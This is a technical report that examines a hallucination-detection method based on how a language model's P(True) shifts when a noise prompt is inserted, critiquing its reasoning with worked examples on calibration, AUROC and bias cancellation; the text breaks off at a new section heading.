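# Probability Shifts Under Prompt Noise as a Signal of Hallucination in Language Models

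## Answer probabilities, noise prompts and the shift between them

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, and some of what it writes is false. A hallucination is a false answer that the model states as if it were true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) calls such errors "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" and reports that three popular models were asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the word only for confident errors, so a wrong guess that the model properly hedges does not count.

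For noise-based detection, a fabrication is a hallucination that the model produces when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Other hallucinations have other causes, such as a popular misconception that appears many times in the training text. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses "factual fabrication" differently, to mean invented information that does not exist in reality.

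A hallucination detector takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for true answers than for false ones. In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) compute this score by measuring the probability the model assigns to its answer before and after they insert distracting text. They treat a large change as a sign of truth because noise can weaken the link between a true answer and its supporting evidence, while a made-up answer has little supporting evidence in the first place. A language model assigns at least two probabilities to any answer it gives, so following the procedure requires knowing which one is changing.

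### Two probabilities for one answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) places this step at the end of the transformer, the network design behind most current models. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

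Engineers often call the raw scores "logits". In statistics, a logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The statistical sense is more useful for studying changes in a probability because its scale has no upper or lower limit. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99 have logits of 0, 2.2 and 4.6. If there are only two possible tokens, the first token's raw score minus the second's equals the logit of the first token's probability.

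The first of the two answer probabilities is the likelihood of the answer's own tokens. If the model gave the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 in turn, the likelihood is their product, 0.68. Kang and colleagues write the same quantity as a sum of logarithms. They also give a length-normalised version, the average log-probability per token, which compensates for the product shrinking as answers get longer.

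An answer's likelihood measures how expected its wording is, which depends only partly on whether the answer is true. Suppose a user asks for the first US president, and the model puts 0.5 on "Washington" and 0.4 on "George Washington". Each string's likelihood suggests doubt, though the model has put a total of 0.9 on the same man. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) described this problem with paraphrases, using the same president as an example. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) still warns that simple token probabilities often fail to capture a model's true confidence in free-form text.

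The second answer probability is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in the same paper. They first had the model answer a question. Then they showed it the question again with its answer labelled as a proposed one, and added: "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability the model gives to the label for "True", which the researcher can read without having the model write anything more. Since the model chooses between the same two labels whether its answer was long or short, paraphrases of the answer no longer split the probability.

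Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples helped. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, though less on tasks that call for long answers. With these aids, the largest model (52 billion parameters) was right far more often on answers it gave a P(True) above 0.5 than on its answers overall. Kadavath and colleagues also observed that models have more difficulty judging their own answers than judging options written by people, possibly because a model's own answers are close to the border between what it would accept and reject.

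P(True) also depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models identical answers, once as the model's own reply and once as the user's. P(True) was 0.158 higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Comparisons of P(True) therefore have to keep the answer in the same role.

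### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can have good calibration, good discrimination, or both. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%. Discrimination is how well the score ranks true answers above false ones.

Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference between calibration and the ability to tell true answers from false ones with a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated because the probability it assigns matches how often it is right. But its scores can't be used to pick out the false answers, because every answer has the same score.

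A model can also rank answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to a false answer and 0.99 to a true one. The true answer ranks higher, but the calibration is bad because both probabilities are at least 0.90 and only half the answers are correct.

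Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated probability, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. An error of zero means perfect calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed this error for P(True) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 disciplines, and the results varied widely. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the error was 0.03 in the base model, which has learned only to continue text, and 0.11 in the instruction-tuned version that people chat with. For the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, it was 0.02 in the base model and 0.65 in the instruction-tuned version.

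The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random true answer above a random false one. For example, if three true answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the true answer scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. So does a model that gives every answer 0.6, because each tie counts as half. An AUROC below 50% means that the score tends to rank false answers above true ones, and reversing the ranking turns 30% into 70%.

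AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Moving every P(True) halfway towards 0.5 would make a calibrated model uncalibrated but leave its AUROC unchanged. Papers do not always distinguish calibration from discrimination. For example, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which this report calls discrimination.

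Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for scores on factual questions and found that most lie between 70% and 85%. In tests by Kang and colleagues on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, P(True) reached 73% with LLaMA-3 8B and 77% with GPT-4o-mini, near the lower end of that range. Scores in this range are less useful in practice than they sound. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 71%, a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong has to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring the error rate down to 5%.

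Discrimination can also fail almost completely outside constructed examples. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports on 13 models that judged answers and stated their confidence in each judgment. Across 17,420 judgments, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct judgments than for incorrect ones. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, the models were more confident when they were wrong.

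### The noise prompt and the shift

A noise prompt is text, or a learned stand-in for text, that an experimenter inserts into the input to disturb the model's judgment. Luo and colleagues instruct the model itself to write one short stylistic sentence that could follow the given answer, under the condition "Do not change the original meaning." This is intended to be a meaning-preserving perturbation, which changes wording or style but leaves the question and its correct answer the same. An evidence-hiding perturbation removes or obscures the part of the input on which a correct answer depends, for example by deleting the decisive sentence from a passage that the model has to read.

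The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Luo and colleagues train a small network that takes in the question and answer and adds a correction to the embeddings of the noise sentence. The result is the learned stand-in, which need not correspond to any readable words. Their finished detector compares the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities, but they use the probabilities to motivate it, and the simpler version based on probabilities is worth understanding first.

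Write Q for the question, A for the answer, N for the noise prompt and T for the closing true-or-false question. The shift is

ΔP = |P(True | Q, A, T) − P(True | Q, A, N, T)|

The first term is the starting probability, P(True) before any noise. The second is P(True) after the noise prompt is inserted between the answer and the closing question. The vertical bars make the shift an absolute difference, so it does not indicate whether the probability rose or dropped. A rise from 0.40 to 0.75 and a drop from 0.75 to 0.40 both give 0.35.

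A model of this kind computes the probability of each token from the tokens before it. Since N comes after the answer, it cannot affect the likelihood of the answer's tokens, and the shift in likelihood would be zero for every answer, true or false. N can change P(True) because the closing question comes after the noise. To change the likelihood, an experimenter would have to put the noise before the answer.

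### One measurement from start to finish

The following example uses two questions and invented probabilities. The first question, which Luo and colleagues take from TriviaQA, is "Who was the next British prime minister after Arthur Balfour?" Suppose the fact appeared often in the model's training data and the model correctly answers "Henry Campbell-Bannerman". The second is the question about Kalai's dissertation, to which the model replies with a plausible title that Kalai never used.

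The experimenter joins the first question, the model's answer and the true-or-false question into one input and runs the model once. The next-token probabilities are 0.81 for "A" (true), 0.09 for "B" (false) and 0.10 for everything else in the vocabulary. Dividing the probability of "A" by the sum for "A" and "B" gives a starting probability of 0.81/0.90 = 0.90. Luo and colleagues skip this division when they compare plain P(True) with their own method, and use the log-probability of "A" directly.

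Next the experimenter inserts a noise sentence after the answer, such as "or so the old schoolbooks would have it". The question and answer stay the same, and the model does not answer again. On the second run, "A" has a probability of 0.44, "B" has 0.36 and the other tokens share 0.20. P(True) is now 0.44/0.80 = 0.55, and the shift is 0.35. Without dividing by the combined probability of "A" and "B", the shift would have been 0.37, because the noise also moved some probability onto other tokens.

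The same two runs on the invented title give the second row of the table.

| Answer (all figures invented) | Starting probability | P(True) after noise | Shift (ΔP) | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell-Bannerman (true, known) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Dissertation title (false, made up) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

To classify an answer by its shift, the experimenter needs a threshold set using other answers whose truth is already known. With a threshold of 0.20, the detector would label the first answer true and the second a hallucination. To evaluate the method, the experimenter measures ΔP on hundreds of labelled answers and computes its AUROC, which requires no threshold. The experimenter should also compute the AUROC of the starting probability on the same answers. In the invented pair, the starting probability is already higher for the true answer (0.90) than for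 the hallucination (0.40).

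## The argument that a large drop marks a known answer

In the invented example, the known answer started with a higher probability and dropped further, so either number would have exposed the hallucination. Luo and colleagues turned to the drop because they found the starting probability unreliable. Detection with plain P(True) assumes that the model gives a true answer a higher probability of "True" than a hallucinated answer to the same question. In their tests of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, plain P(True) reached an AUROC of only 51% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and between 52% and 59% on three other datasets. With LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, it reached 77% on TriviaQA but only 53% on TruthfulQA.

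Luo and colleagues suggest that the model's probabilities fail to match the true distribution of truthful answers. On their account, biases build up as the input passes through the model's layers and distort the final output. They therefore compare two readings from the same model:

ΔP_θ(Q, A, N, T) = |P_θ(True | Q, A, T) − P_θ(True | Q, A, N, T)|

This is the shift from the worked example, with a subscript θ for the model's trained parameters. The vertical bar in each pair of brackets means "given", and Q includes a reading passage if the dataset supplies one. The noise prompt N is again between the answer A and the true-or-false question T. Nothing else differs between the two readings, so any change in P(True) comes from inserting N.

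### Two reasons for measuring a difference

The first reason is that subtracting one reading from the other removes any bias they share, since both come from the same model under similar conditions. Suppose the model adds 0.10 to P(True) whatever the answer. A reading that should be 0.70 before the noise comes out as 0.80, and one that should be 0.50 after it comes out as 0.60. The difference is 0.20 with or without the bias. Luo and colleagues write that the subtraction "may partially cancel out" such biases. Their caution is justified because the bias cancels completely only if the noise doesn't change its size.

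Even perfect cancellation would not favour one reading of the shift over the other, because a cleaner measurement would be just as useful to someone who believed that the probabilities of hallucinated answers shift more.

The second reason supplies the direction. Luo and colleagues argue that sensitivity to noise can indicate how confident the model is in an answer. They state this for a model whose probabilities roughly match the true distribution, which is an awkward condition for a method meant to deal with a mismatch. Their reasoning has five steps:

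1. A true answer starts with a high P(True).
2. The noise prompt obscures the evidence that supports the answer.
3. P(True) for a true answer therefore falls a long way.
4. A hallucinated answer starts with a P(True) that is low or unstable, because the model lacks strong evidence for it.
5. P(True) for a hallucinated answer therefore barely moves.

On this reasoning, P(True) fell much further for Campbell-Bannerman than for the dissertation title because only the first answer was based on knowledge, which the noise obscured.

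### Whether true answers start high and false ones low

Luo and colleagues cite *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) for the claim that models are usually confident in correct answers. But Jiang and colleagues asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question-answering tasks, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". On a multiple-choice question about which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, T5 gave the correct answer, photosynthesis, a probability of 0.00 and gave respiration 1.00. In another example, rewording a correct answer from "devoted" to "dedicated" raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94.

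These models are old, and Jiang and colleagues measured the likelihood of the answer's own tokens instead of P(True). Their findings therefore don't refute the claim for current models, but they are poor support for it.

Luo and colleagues also say that language models tend to produce well-calibrated token probabilities, citing *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). That paper tested image and document classifiers and found that modern neural networks are "poorly calibrated". It also found that a simple rescaling of the outputs corrects much of the problem on most datasets, but Luo and colleagues' formula uses the model's probabilities without rescaling.

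Kadavath and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that language models can give well-calibrated probabilities when choosing among explicit options, and that calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. But P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers when the prompt had no worked examples, and the prompts that Luo and colleagues print have none. A true answer that starts near 50% has much less room to fall than one that starts at 90%.

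The argument also has a problem that doesn't depend on the citations. If true answers reliably started with a high P(True) and hallucinated answers with a low one, plain P(True) would already separate them and the noise would be unnecessary. Plain P(True) had an AUROC of 51% for Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, so the two assumptions about starting probability cannot both be right for most answers there. The shift might still work in that case, but it would need a different explanation.

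The phrase "low or unstable" also covers two different situations. An answer that starts with a low P(True) has little room to fall, but the shift also counts rises. An answer that starts at 0.20 can fall by at most 0.20 but rise by as much as 0.80. Its shift is sure to be small only if the noise does not raise P(True).

Luo and colleagues infer that the noise has limited impact both when P(True) is low and when it is unstable. The inference is plausible only for answers whose P(True) starts low and stays low. An unstable probability changes easily, so an extra sentence ought to move it more than it would move a stable one.

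Some researchers reject the idea that known answers are the ones more sensitive to noise. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, start from the hypothesis that well-learned facts are robust to small disturbances because the model learned them from many different contexts. They study false answers that a model gives with high confidence and whose output probabilities, by their definition, also stay nearly the same under slight noise. If they are right, noise should cause only a small probability shift for both known facts and these confident errors. They therefore measure how noise affects the gradient, the set of adjustments that a training step would make to the model's parameters.

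### What "there exist some noise prompts" establishes

From the five steps, Luo and colleagues conclude that "there exist some noise prompts N such that"

ΔP_θ(Q, A_Truth, N, T) > ΔP_θ(Q, A_Hallu, N, T)

Here A_Truth is a true answer and A_Hallu is a hallucinated answer to the same question, and the same noise follows both. The conclusion is weak, since one suitable noise prompt is enough to make it true for a given pair of answers.

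Such a prompt is often easy to imagine. In the question about Balfour's successor, the hallucinated answer is "Winston Churchill". The sentence "Campbell-Bannerman never became prime minister" would probably lower P(True) for the true answer and leave P(True) for Churchill near its low starting value. A sentence supporting Churchill as the answer could raise P(True) for the false answer by more than it changed P(True) for the true one. So for the same pair of answers, some noise prompts may shift P(True) more for the true answer and others more for the false one, and Luo and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with both.

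Neither sentence would satisfy their rules for writing noise, but the inequality doesn't include those rules. It also doesn't specify how to find a suitable prompt without knowing which answer is true. Someone using a detector has to choose the noise in advance, and the invented shifts below show why that matters.

| Answer (all figures invented) | Shift with noise X | Shift with noise Y |
|---|---|---|
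| Question 1, true answer | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Question 1, false answer | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Question 2, true answer | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Question 2, false answer | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Noise X moves the true answer more on question 1, and noise Y does so on question 2. Each question therefore has a noise prompt that works, as Luo and colleagues conclude, but this does not imply that one noise prompt works for every question. Using X for both questions gives an AUROC of 50%, and so does using Y for both. Using X for question 1 and Y for question 2 gives 100%, but an experimenter with only these figures would already need to know the true answers to pick that combination.

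Even a noise prompt that shifted the true answer more than the false one on every question might make a poor detector. A detector usually sees one answer per question and compares its shift with a fixed threshold, so in effect it compares answers to different questions. Suppose a prompt gives shifts of 0.10 for the true answer and 0.05 for the false one on an obscure question, and 0.40 and 0.30 on a familiar one. The true answer shifts more on both questions, but no threshold separates the true answers from the false ones, because the false answer to the familiar question shifts three times as far as the true answer to the obscure one. The AUROC across these four answers is 75%.

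A detector works only if true answers usually shift more than false answers, including false answers to other questions, when the experimenter chooses the noise by a fixed rule. Only measurements on answers labelled true or false can establish that.

Luo and colleagues take the existence of suitable prompts as a reason to search for them. They train their noise on 100 labelled question-answer pairs, with an objective that rewards large changes for true answers and small changes for hallucinated ones. This is a sensible way to look for a useful N, but success would not show that the noise works by obscuring evidence, because training can exploit any difference between the true and hallucinated answers.

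### Noise that must leave the meaning unchanged

The argument also conflicts with how Luo and colleagues write their noise. They suggest that a noise prompt may "disrupt the input context and obscure the key evidence supporting the prediction". Yet they require the noise to be a stylistic sentence that keeps the original meaning, so that it doesn't introduce contradictions. They also exclude explanations, symbols and unrelated content.

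A sentence that follows this instruction is a meaning-preserving perturbation, but the argument depends on a perturbation that hides evidence. In one of Luo and colleagues' reading-comprehension examples, the passage describes Emperor Xian as the last emperor of the Eastern Han dynasty, and the question asks for the last Han emperor. A stylistic sentence after the answer removes nothing from the passage, so the decisive words are still in the input when the model reaches the true-or-false question.

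Trivia questions come without a passage, so the evidence is what the model learned about the subject in training. The sentence doesn't remove that knowledge either, and it doesn't change the names in the question and answer, which the model uses to retrieve the knowledge.

If the added sentence is irrelevant to whether the answer is true, a well-supported judgment should survive it, while a poorly supported one seems more likely to change with the style of the surrounding text. On this view, a large shift suggests that the model may not know the answer, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues propose.

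There are two possible replies. First, irrelevant text can still distract a model, so a sentence might weaken the model's use of the evidence without removing any of it. This needs to be demonstrated, and the effect would also have to be larger for true answers than for false ones. Second, the sentence is only a starting point. Luo and colleagues then adjust its embeddings through training, and the instruction to preserve meaning does not apply to the adjusted version. That version could therefore hide evidence even though the original sentence did not.

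The second reply makes the written sentence much less important, and the results are consistent with this. When Luo and colleagues removed the writing instruction from their trained detector, its average AUROC fell only from 75.38% to 74.95%, and its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 79.07% to 79.95%.

Luo and colleagues also draw on research into how models store facts, including *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They then added random noise only to the embeddings of the subject, which is "The Space Needle" in this example. The noise was three times as large as the embeddings' usual variation. Across 1,000 factual statements, the probability of the correct completion fell by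 an average of 18.6 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a known answer can become less probable when noise hides what the answer depends on. Obscuring the subject removes much of the model's information about which landmark the prompt names. But Meng and colleagues tested only facts that the model knew, without comparing them with fabricated answers. They also measured the probability of the answer itself instead of P(True). Their result cannot be applied to a stylistic sentence that leaves the subject fully legible.

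### Earlier uses of sensitivity to noise

In June 2025, Luo and colleagues described themselves as "the first to leverage the sensitivity of LLMs to input perturbations" for detecting hallucinations, but other researchers had already done so. The closest predecessor is *LLM Hallucination Reasoning with Zero-shot Knowledge Test* (Lee, Hsu and Chen, November 2024), which adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject and treats a small effect on the text's probabilities as a sign of fabrication. Lee and colleagues read the signal in the same direction as Luo and colleagues, and their noise fits the argument about hidden evidence better than a stylistic sentence does.

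Luo and colleagues still differ from Lee and colleagues by placing the noise after the answer, training it for each question-answer pair, and comparing the model's internal states. They could more easily defend a claim to be the first to combine these steps.

Researchers had the broader idea of disturbing the input to catch false answers even earlier, but they usually treated instability as the warning sign. In October 2023, *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* described a method that rewords a question in several ways and checks whether the model's answers stay consistent. It reorders the options in multiple-choice questions and changes the people's names in arithmetic problems. *SAC3* followed a month later with a similar check, in which a model writes equivalent questions and a second prompt filters out any whose meaning has changed.

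Machine translation research has linked perturbation to hallucination since at least 2018. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) cites work from that year for the term "hallucinations under perturbation", which refers to cases where a small change to the source text, such as a misspelling, makes the translation much worse. Because the perturbation causes the hallucination, this tests the system's robustness more than it checks an answer the system has already given.

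In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to find answers that are confident and wrong. In their main example, GPT-3 wrongly answered "No" to the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" with a likelihood of 92%. Asking the same question again tends to produce the same confident error, so they reworded it four times. GPT-3 answered "Yes" twice and "No" twice, with likelihoods between 83% and 97%. Since only half of the new answers matched the original, their method lowered the confidence score to 0.50. Across five models and four question-answering datasets, the method cut expected calibration error by about half on average compared with the alternatives they tested.

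Gao and colleagues also tried adding "dummy tokens" to the question, such as line breaks, ellipses or extra question marks. Like the stylistic sentence Luo and colleagues use, these should hardly affect the meaning. Gao and colleagues add the tokens before the model answers, and if the answer changes, they count that against it. Luo and colleagues add their sentence after the model answers, and if the model's judgment of the answer changes, they count that in the answer's favour.

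## Whether the argument needs a calibrated model

Luo and colleagues treat a large change in probability as evidence for the answer only if P_θ ≈ P_true, where P_θ is the model's distribution and P_true is the true one. This condition could mean that the model's probability for every answer equals the true probability that the answer is correct, or only that the model is calibrated, or only that it discriminates between true and false answers. The argument leads to a different result under each reading.

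### If P(True) equals the true probability

Most factual answers are simply true or false, so their "true probability" here means how often an answer is correct among all cases that look the same on the available information. If that information settles whether each answer is true, the true probability is 1 for every true answer and 0 for every false one. P(True) would then have an AUROC of 100%, and no other score could improve on it.

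With less information, the true probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but ranking by them is still the best anyone can do. Take two unrelated answers with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The chance that the first is true and the second false is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. AUROC counts exactly these pairs, so a detector should rank the first answer higher. For any two probabilities p and q, the difference between the two chances is

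p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

This is positive whenever p is larger than q. A score that always ranks the answer with the higher true probability first therefore has the highest possible AUROC, as *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) also proves. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves the stronger result that ranking by true probability lets through at least as many true answers as any other score that lets through the same share of false answers. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best test for deciding between two hypotheses.

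This result also covers the shift. The experimenter computes ΔP from the question, the answer and a noise sentence that the model wrote from them, so ΔP contains no new information about whether the answer is true. If P(True) equals the true probability, ranking by the shift can therefore at best tie with ranking by P(True). It would tie if the noise halved every probability, because ΔP would then be half the starting probability. If the noise made ΔP order the answers differently, the ranking would be worse.

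If the noise sentence adds no information, the true probability is the same with it and without it. A model whose P(True) matched that probability on both inputs would show zero shift for every answer. A large drop for a true answer therefore means that at least one of the two P(True) values is wrong.

### If the model is only calibrated

Calibration is a much weaker condition. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The classifier is calibrated, but the group could contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do, and 0.6 would be wrong for both.

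They call the resulting error the grouping loss. It is easy to calculate with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If the two subgroups are equally large, predicting a constant risk of 0.6 gives a Brier score of 0.24. The grouping loss accounts for 0.16 of this, which is the variance of the true risks around 0.6. The other 0.08 is chance that would remain even if the classifier knew each subgroup's risk, and the calibration error is zero. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to language models, whose confidence can have zero calibration error because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

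Here the shift could be useful. Suppose a model gives a P(True) of 0.6 to 200 answers. The 100 about familiar subjects are all true, but only 20 of the 100 about obscure subjects are. P(True) is calibrated but has an AUROC of 50%. If the noise moves P(True) by 0.30 for the familiar subjects and by 0.10 for the obscure ones, treating a larger shift as a sign of truth gives an AUROC of 92%. If the noise moves P(True) more for the obscure subjects instead, the same rule gives 8%. The shift can therefore add information to a calibrated P(True), but calibration doesn't determine whether a larger shift indicates a true answer or a false one.

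Calibration also does not ensure that true answers start with a high P(True). Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call calibration "only a minimal requirement for predictors". A model that gives every answer a P(True) of 0.2 and is right 20% of the time is calibrated, and all its true answers start at 0.2.

Calibration does guarantee that true answers start higher on average, unless all the scores are equal. Write S for P(True) and π for the share of answers that are true. In a calibrated model, an answer with score s is true with probability s, so the average score is E[S²]/π among true answers and (π − E[S²])/(1 − π) among false ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives

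gap = Var(S) / (π(1 − π))

The gap between the average starting probabilities of true and false answers can be tiny. If a calibrated model gives half its answers a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.4, true answers start at 0.52 on average and false ones at 0.48. With so small a gap, it would be hard to call one group known and the other made up.

### The premise about starting probability

Luo and colleagues' argument requires true answers to start with high probability and false ones with low probability. This is mainly a claim about discrimination, and it can hold without calibration. A model that gave every true answer 0.7 and every false answer 0.2 would satisfy the premise, but it would be miscalibrated because all its answers at 0.7 would be right.

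Good ranking is not quite enough, however, because the scores can all be high. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* compares two predictors that are each right 65% of the time. One always reports 65% confidence and the other 99%. They have the same AUROC, but the second predictor's false answers start at 99%.

A score can also reach a high AUROC from question difficulty alone. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty, with ten answers to each, and scored every answer only by the difficulty of its question. This score had a calibration error of just 0.01 and an AUROC of 83%, but it could not separate a true answer from a false one to the same question, because both received the same score.

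Luo and colleagues' inequality compares two answers to the same question. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) tests P(True) on this kind of comparison, using only problems for which a model produced both right and wrong answers and calculating AUROC separately for each problem. Across 20 settings, including sets of competition mathematics problems, the average AUROC ranged from 44% to 72% and was below 60% in 15. These problems require long reasoning, so recalled facts may behave differently. Still, the results give little support to a general assumption that a true answer starts higher than a false answer to the same question.

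### Which biases the subtraction removes

Luo and colleagues also measure a difference to cancel bias. A difference does cancel a fixed amount added to the probability, as in the earlier example with 0.10. But softmax computes probabilities from raw scores, so a constant preference for the label "True" in those scores adds a fixed amount to the logit rather than to the probability.

Suppose the noise lowers the logit from 1 to 0. The probability falls from 0.731 to 0.500, a drop of 0.231. With a bias of 2 added to both readings, the logit falls from 3 to 2 and the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.881, a drop of 0.072. The noise lowers the logit by the same amount in both cases, but the shift in probability is less than a third as large with the bias.

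A shared bias of this kind can even reverse the comparison between a true answer and a false one:

| Answer (all figures invented) | Logit before and after noise | Shift (ΔP) | Logit with a bias of 2 | Shift with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 → 0 | 0.231 | 3 → 2 | 0.072 |
| False | −2 → −2.8 | 0.062 | 0 → −0.8 | 0.190 |

Without the bias, the true answer's probability shifts almost four times as far as the false one's. With the bias, the false answer's probability shifts more than twice as far as the true one's, even though the bias doesn't change which answer starts out more probable. Measuring the fall in logits instead would solve this problem, because the falls are 1.0 and 0.8 with or without the bias.

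Subtracting logits does not remove a bias that multiplies them. If overconfidence doubles every logit, a fall of 1 becomes a fall of 2. This affects the threshold, but it can change the ranking only if the factor varies between answers. For example, doubling only the false answer's logits in the table would turn its fall of 0.8 into 1.6, which is larger than the true answer's fall of 1.0.

Correcting a model's overconfidence can require dividing its logits by a large factor. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 554 placement decisions that GPT-4.1 made from images. The model's average confidence was 0.973, but only 53% of the decisions were correct. Dividing the logits by 16.5 brought the average confidence into line with the accuracy.

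There is good evidence that subtraction can help when two measurements contain the same error. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured the log-likelihood a model assigns to a claim after a description of factual statements and again after a description of non-factual ones, then subtracted one from the other. If the errors in the two log-likelihoods are ε₁ and ε₀, the error in the difference is ε₁ − ε₀, so any error they share cancels.

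Srey and colleagues also calculate how much this improves calibration. Suppose the two errors have the same mean, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, and the share of true claims is known. The difference between the errors then has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). A change in a logit changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, so

calibration error ≤ (σ / 2√2) × √(1 − ρ)

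With σ = 1, this limit falls from 0.35 when the errors are uncorrelated to 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9. Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cut the expected calibration error from about 0.29 to 0.14. The difference had an AUROC of 69%, compared with 63% and 60% for the two log-likelihoods alone.

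But the two readings in this method have opposite purposes. A true claim should be more likely after the description of factual statements and less likely after the other description. Subtraction therefore keeps the information about truth and removes influences such as how common the words are. Luo and colleagues' two readings, by contrast, both estimate whether the answer is true. Subtracting one from the other removes a shared bias, but it also removes whatever they agree on about the truth. This leaves the effect of the noise, which is useful only if it differs between true and false answers.

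Another way to remove bias is to compare P(True) across different answers to the same question. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) does this because models tend to affirm any answer that a prompt contains. For open-ended questions, the model generates four plausible alternatives to its answer. The method computes *e*^(P(True)/τ) for each candidate, where τ is a constant set for each model, and divides the original answer's value by the total. A bias that adds the same amount to every P(True) cancels, because it multiplies all the terms by the same factor. For Llama 3.2-3B, this lowered the calibration error from 0.161 to 0.065 across 2,000 questions. Unlike the shift, the result still depends directly on how strongly the model favours its answer over the alternatives.

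### Whether both reasons can hold at once

The two reasons for using the shift depend on conflicting assumptions about the model's probabilities. Cancelling bias is worthwhile only if they are wrong, while treating sensitivity as a sign of confidence is supposed to work when they are roughly right.

Cancellation also has a limited effect on hallucination detection. A bias that adds the same amount to P(True) for every answer doesn't change the ranking, so removing it would improve calibration but leave the AUROC of plain P(True) the same. Only a bias that varies between answers can make the ranking worse.

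Both reasons can hold if P(True) combines a sound judgment with a bias specific to each answer. Suppose P(True) for a true answer has no bias and falls from 0.60 to 0.40 under noise. For a false answer, the underlying judgment falls from 0.30 to 0.25, but a familiar name in the answer adds 0.40 both with and without noise, so P(True) falls from 0.70 to 0.65. Plain P(True) ranks the false answer higher. Ranking by the size of the shift puts the true answer first, because its P(True) falls by 0.20 and the false answer's falls by 0.05.

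This is probably the most defensible version of the argument. It allows P(True) to be uncalibrated, or even to discriminate poorly, but requires the underlying judgment to discriminate and the noise to disturb that judgment without changing the bias. The last requirement is doubtful if biases depend on the surrounding text.

### How much confidence depends on the wording

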